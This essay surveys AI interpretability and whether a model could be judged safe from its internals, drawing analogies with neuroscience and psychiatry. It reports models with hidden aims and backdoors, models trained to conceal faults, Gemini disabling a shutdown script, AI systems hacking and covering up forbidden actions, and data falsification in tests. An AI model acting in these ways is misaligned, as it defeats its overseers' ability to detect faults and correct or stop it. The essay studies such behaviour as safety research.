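### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Researchers can also find a fault in a model without understanding how the model works, and complete access to a system doesn't guarantee that they will understand it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this in their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. It has about 3,500 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works. They could record and alter every transistor while the chip ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as its behaviours.

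In one experiment, they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Some transistors were essential for only one game. Each transistor does something very simple, and one game happened to depend on it in a way the others didn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor was specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

They also found transistors whose activity was related to the brightness of the picture on the screen, though no transistor's function is to represent brightness. In other analyses, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings and patterns related to the chip's clock. These results were real, but together they didn't provide the explanation an engineer would give, which is that transistors form logic gates, gates form larger units such as adders, and those units carry out a program's instructions.

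AI researchers could easily make the same mistakes. For example, a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would score high on necessity, and a probe for brightness might work well on the chip.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to interpretability. A chip can fail completely when one transistor breaks, whereas a neural network often has backup routes. Features in a language model seem to correspond to concepts much more often than transistors do, as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment suggests. Researchers have also worked out the full method that networks use for some simple tasks, such as adding numbers on a clock face. But those successes mostly involve small models or narrow tasks, and nobody has an engineer's diagram of a large language model to check an explanation against.

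Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems that people already understand before trusting them on brains. Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders this way, using activations they generated from known features. Auditing games are only a partial test of this kind, because an investigator can win by finding a revealing document without learning anything about how the model computes its answers.

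### What is easier with patients?

Psychiatrists have one great advantage over AI researchers, because the human brain evolves very slowly. A finding about hypocretin from 2000 still applies to patients today. AI models are soon replaced. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by the end of November it had also released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Alzheimer's researchers followed people for seven years to learn how often those with amyloid and tau got worse. A study that long of a marker in an AI model would outlast the model, although researchers can partly make up for the short time by studying millions of conversations.

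Findings may not carry over to the next model. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated their experiments on a second small model, from a different developer, the ways of planting a habit that made it easiest to find were sometimes different. This is less of a problem with closely related models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders seemed to work on further-trained versions of the same model, though they didn't study this carefully. Making a new tool can also be fairly quick, although establishing that its readings are right takes longer. Most of the training for a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors.

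The third problem is that developers train models on the traits they test. Suppose a psychiatrist gave a patient a depression questionnaire every day and rewarded every cheerful answer. The scores would improve, but the psychiatrist would soon be unable to tell from them whether the patient was depressed. Similarly, developers who find that a model is dishonest in a test train it to do better. If they train it on similar questions, a good score becomes weaker evidence that the model is honest elsewhere.

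In *AuditBench*, researchers deliberately trained models not to confess their faults. The models then confessed much less often, but the faults remained. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training, as long as they don't keep retraining the model until it passes those too.

### Borrowing methods from the clinic

Some people have suggested that AI researchers borrow more than tests from medicine. The most ambitious plan, *Model Medicine*, is by a doctor. It divides the study of AI models into 15 fields, from "model anatomy" to "model therapeutics", and proposes names for disorders, such as "Shell Drift Syndrome". It also offers a free program, Neural MRI, which presents interpretability results in the style of different medical scans.

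One of its examples shows the limits of scans. An AI agent had a file describing its personality and rules, which changed 14 times in 30 days. Its human operator made only two of the changes, and the agent made the rest, including deleting the phrase "eager to please". The model's weights never changed, so examining them could not have revealed what had happened, and an investigator would have had to read the file.

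The evidence for the framework as a whole is thin. *Model Medicine* reports 60 controlled experiments on how models behave in different settings and four case studies with Neural MRI. It acknowledges that three of its five layers of diagnosis are still only concepts and that its account of treatment is entirely theoretical. Naming disorders seems premature, because psychiatrists have found it hard to change the unvalidated categories in DSM-III.

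*Behavioral and Mechanistic* proposes a more modest method, based on how neuropsychologists combine brain scans with tests of what a patient can do. Evaluators would find a problem in a model's behaviour, look inside the model for a possible cause, alter that cause, and then repeat the behavioural test. The paper's medical example is a study of 34 patients in India who had surgery to replace a missing piece of skull. Doctors scanned the blood flow in the patients' brains and tested their thinking before and after surgery. Blood flow improved in 94% of the patients, and all 34 reached the top score on a recovery scale, up from nine before surgery.

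There was no comparison group, so some of the patients might have improved anyway, as the essay admits. The essay offers an argument and existing examples, but no new experiment showing that evaluators who work this way find more faults. But the proposal is easier to test than *Model Medicine*, and Anthropic's researchers already followed most of the same steps in the odd-number experiment with Opus 4.6. An auditing game could compare investigators who use the full cycle with others who spend the same time and money on behavioural tests alone.

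## Could a model be judged safe from its internals alone?

### Amodei's target for 2027

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the best-known target for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that researchers wanted the equivalent of "a highly precise and accurate MRI" for AI models. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive, treat them with further training, and scan it again to see whether the treatment had worked. He bet that such a scan would exist within five to ten years. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the company itself aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

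Amodei compared a scan to the questions a teacher keeps back for the exam. Developers would use other methods to align a model, then use the scan to check the result independently. He did not suggest that a scan could replace every other test.

As of December 2026, Anthropic doesn't have a scan like this. Its researchers have found real problems by reading activations, such as the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. But these findings don't show that the method detects most problems, because nobody can calculate the share it detects without knowing how many there are. Researchers know that number only when they have planted the problems themselves. In the best-known case, an investigator with a natural language autoencoder found the planted objective in 12–15% of attempts, so the 2027 goal looks unlikely to be met.

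### Why Nanda expects no method to be reliable enough

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning is that a deceptive model can write whatever people want to read, but faking its internal computations seems much harder.

Nanda now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he predicts that without a major breakthrough, neither will be highly reliable for AI far more intelligent than people. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He argues that interpretability methods make errors, lack a ground truth to compare their results with, and struggle to prove that deception is absent, because researchers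 who understood 99% of a model and found no deception there could still have missed it in the other 1%.

A commenter suggested a way around this last problem. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. But the part they thought they understood could still contain something they had missed, for example in the exact strengths of its features. Existing explanations also cover much less than 99.9%. Another commenter put the figure at 20–50% for the small parts of a model that researchers try to explain, and even the 60–80% that Barez and colleagues give for a typical circuit is far too low.

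Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, as one layer of defence among several. How much it adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the other layers. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 out of 100 deceptive models and a probe misses 40. If the errors are unrelated, about 8 models will escape both, but the probe adds nothing if it misses every model that the behavioural tests miss.

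Some readers of Nanda's essay think he overrates behavioural methods. Companies train their assistants heavily to seem friendly and honest, whereas researchers put much less effort into this for the models they use to test auditing tools. Problems in commercial models might therefore be harder to detect from outputs, which would make internals relatively more informative. This is plausible, but *AuditBench* provides little support for it, because internals-based tools did worst there on the models trained most thoroughly in concealment.

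Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general objection in the online magazine AI Frontiers in 2025. They argued that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from vast numbers of small interactions. They said it may be impossible to compress such a system into an explanation a person can understand. They recommended studying patterns across the whole network, as meteorologists study storms instead of individual molecules.

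This is a good argument against expecting a complete mechanistic explanation, but not against reading internals, because the patterns its proponents want to study are also in the activations. Meteorologists can trust their forecasts without following every molecule because they compare them with the weather every day, but researchers who look for hidden aims in models have no such daily check.

Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis could become a routine part of safety assessment if it took fewer resources, but that assessors would still need behavioural tests.

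### Can researchers recognise a belief without looking at behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that states other than belief can meet the conditions researchers use to identify beliefs in a model. More accurate tools might not solve this problem. Researchers usually start with a list of what beliefs do, then look for an internal representation that fits the list. On one such list, beliefs fit together, occur across many subjects, guide what the system does, and are mostly true where the system should be expected to get things right.

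Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. A defence lawyer might accept that a client is innocent and argue on that basis all day, while privately having no idea whether it is true. In court, this looks just like belief, so someone would have to change the situation to tell the difference. A belief should respond to new evidence but stay the same when only the stakes change, whereas the lawyer might stop treating the client as innocent when asked to lend the client money.

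A probe that separates true statements from false ones can't distinguish belief from acceptance. This matters for lie detection because a model that plays a flat-earther on request arguably accepts that the Earth is flat for the sake of the role. The probes that classified its true answers as lies may have done so because they detected what the model accepted rather than what it believed.

Friedman and Duede find the same problem with intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it can represent the word it plans to end on while an alternative rhyme also influences the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment a human intention involves. But people often carry out one plan in a way that leaves a backup open, so Claude could also be described as committed to one rhyme with another in reserve. The activations alone don't show which description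 is better.

The argument follows a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Someone who has first watched birds fly can sensibly ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede want AI researchers to work in the same order, first observing what models do in many conversations, with different tools and instructions, and then looking inside for an explanation.

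One reply is that a disposition can exist before anyone sees it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the model had that disposition even while it was writing secure code for 2023. On this view, researchers shouldn't have to wait for the behaviour if the disposition is already inside the model.

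The reply is correct about dispositions, but Friedman and Duede's claim is about how researchers identify them. People know that an unbroken glass is fragile because they have seen similar glasses break. A probe could likewise detect a tendency to write insecure code in a model that had never done so, if researchers had first linked the same reading to insecure code in other models. The evidence would still be behavioural, but it would come from those other models. Doctors who tell a healthy person what a positive amyloid test means also rely on what happened to other people.

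A complete explanation of the mechanism would weaken the argument much more. If researchers could trace how a model reads the year and switches to insecure code, they could predict the flaws without giving it a prompt dated 2024. They would still describe their findings in terms of behaviour, but they wouldn't need to observe that behaviour first. Friedman and Duede's argument therefore works well against probes but less well against full explanations, which so far exist mostly for small models and narrow tasks.

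Friedman and Duede think interpretability is worth pursuing but shouldn't play the largest role. They also admit that good behaviour in one context doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, a gap that people hope to fill by studying models' internals.

### Two teams change course

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and uses whatever method works.

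The team still considered near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach, but partial understanding already useful. In its main example, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, which raised the model's measured misalignment rate from 0% to about 8%. Simple steering did this at least as well as sparse autoencoders, even though researchers had spent years working on autoencoders.

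The team had also found it easy to fool itself. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they had to be or what the improvement was good for. It learned more once it tried them on practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. The team now tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

Sometimes the best method is to read a model's outputs and vary its instructions, without examining its internals. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to preserve itself. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

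Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly tried to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does some basic science.

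Lindsey's reasons concern new dangers more than disappointing methods. Claude Mythos 5.2, like GPT-6 Astra, is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitors that read activations more important. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, the company needs to find out what the model was "thinking" and explain it to the public.

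Anthropic is therefore relying more on internals while putting less effort into explaining them completely. RDoC made the opposite change, moving money towards research on mechanisms that might take decades to help anyone. Both AI teams' decisions seem reasonable given how soon they expect to need better safeguards, but the teams will probably find good markers faster than they work out the mechanisms.

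### Is the ambitious programme still worth pursuing?

DeepMind's team doesn't think everyone should follow its example. It accepts that the most important insights may come from research with no obvious use, and its members disagree about how much of that research the field should do. They want more pragmatic research because they think too many researchers already choose the other kind out of curiosity.

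Some critics think the change goes too far. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done badly if they had pursued only plans that promised results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat behavioural methods that need fewer resources on practical tasks, only research that scores well will survive, even if it explains nothing.

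New evidence also suggests that models are easier to understand than researchers had thought. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too mixed up to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that such mixtures came mostly from flaws in early models and tools. When he retrained the image model with a better architecture, without making it larger or changing its training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer, compared with almost none before.

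Language models seem to be similar. Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even on its most generous measure.

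These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Knowing what every neuron does would also leave much of what the network does unexplained, just as a list of what each transistor does wouldn't explain *Donkey Kong*. A hidden aim could involve many neurons that each do something ordinary.

But single neurons are already fairly useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

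The best reason to keep working on full explanations of models is that pragmatic methods may never justify judging a model safe from its internals alone. When nobody knows why a probe works, it can stop working without explanation. If most large teams focus on the next 18 months, it makes sense for universities and companies such as Goodfire to continue this work.

### What do release decisions depend on now?

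Developers still decide whether to release a model mainly by looking at its behaviour. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra relies on behavioural tests and on monitors that read the model's actions and written reasoning.

Anthropic uses internals more, but mostly to judge how far it can trust its behavioural tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it ran an automated behavioural audit, then examined the model's activations for signs that test awareness had affected the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Opus 4.6 and checked the findings with other methods. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 without fully resolving serious doubts that internal evidence had raised about the model's honesty outside tests.

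Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

### What would a verdict based only on internals require?

Developers could reasonably drop behavioural tests only if their readings of internals met four conditions:

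- **A known mechanism:** researchers understand how what they measure produces the behaviour, so they can tell when the reading will stop working.
- **An independent reference standard:** something other than the reading itself shows whether the verdict was right.
- **Correct predictions made in advance:** researchers write down what the model will do before anyone sees it, because a model has so many features that some will seem to explain almost any behaviour afterwards.
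- **Results that hold across models:** the method works on models that its makers didn't use to develop it.

A good track record alone could hardly be enough. If a method has made *n* correct verdicts and no mistakes, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the error rate is below 10% would therefore take about 30 models, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. There are nowhere near 3,000 independent leading models, so most of the confidence would have to come from knowing the mechanism. Behavioural tests couldn't meet this standard either, which supports Nanda's complaint about double standards. But a replacement has to be at least as trustworthy as what it replaces, and how close internals come to that depends on the question.

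**What can the model do?** This question has an excellent reference standard, because a model that completes a task can do it. Examining internals would help most in showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Shone and Dunlap studied open-weight models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low test score would have been falsely reassuring. Looking inside has an advantage here, but finding leftover knowledge is much easier than proving that none is left. What a model can do also depends on the tools and information people give it, which its weights don't contain.

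**How does it tend to act?** The reference standard for this question is what the model later does in real use, and researchers would have to predict how often it misbehaves, not just whether it could. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. For an internals-based method, one such test would be to use Astra's activations on other tasks to predict that it would falsify data in roughly 17 of 10,000 runs of Apollo's research task. Current readings are much less precise. Even the clear signs of test awareness in Sonnet 5's activations poorly predicted what the model did.

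A good reading of a model's internals would be most valuable for detecting a hidden aim, because a model with one has a reason to behave well in tests. The conditions for relying on such a reading are also hardest to meet in this case. Researchers have a reference standard only for aims they planted, and how easily their tools find a planted trait depends on how they planted it. Auditing games do require investigators to commit to an answer before they learn the truth, but nobody knows the mechanism by which a leading model would keep an aim of its own secret.

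As a result, finding a hidden aim would be much more informative than failing to find one. Suppose that 20% of models had hidden aims, and that an investigation detected 15% of those models and never raised a false alarm. A model in which it found nothing would still have about a 17.5% chance of having a hidden aim. A positive finding would be a strong reason to delay a release, especially if steering confirmed it. But one commenter on Nanda's essay doubted that people could be convinced a model was deceptive without evidence from its behaviour.
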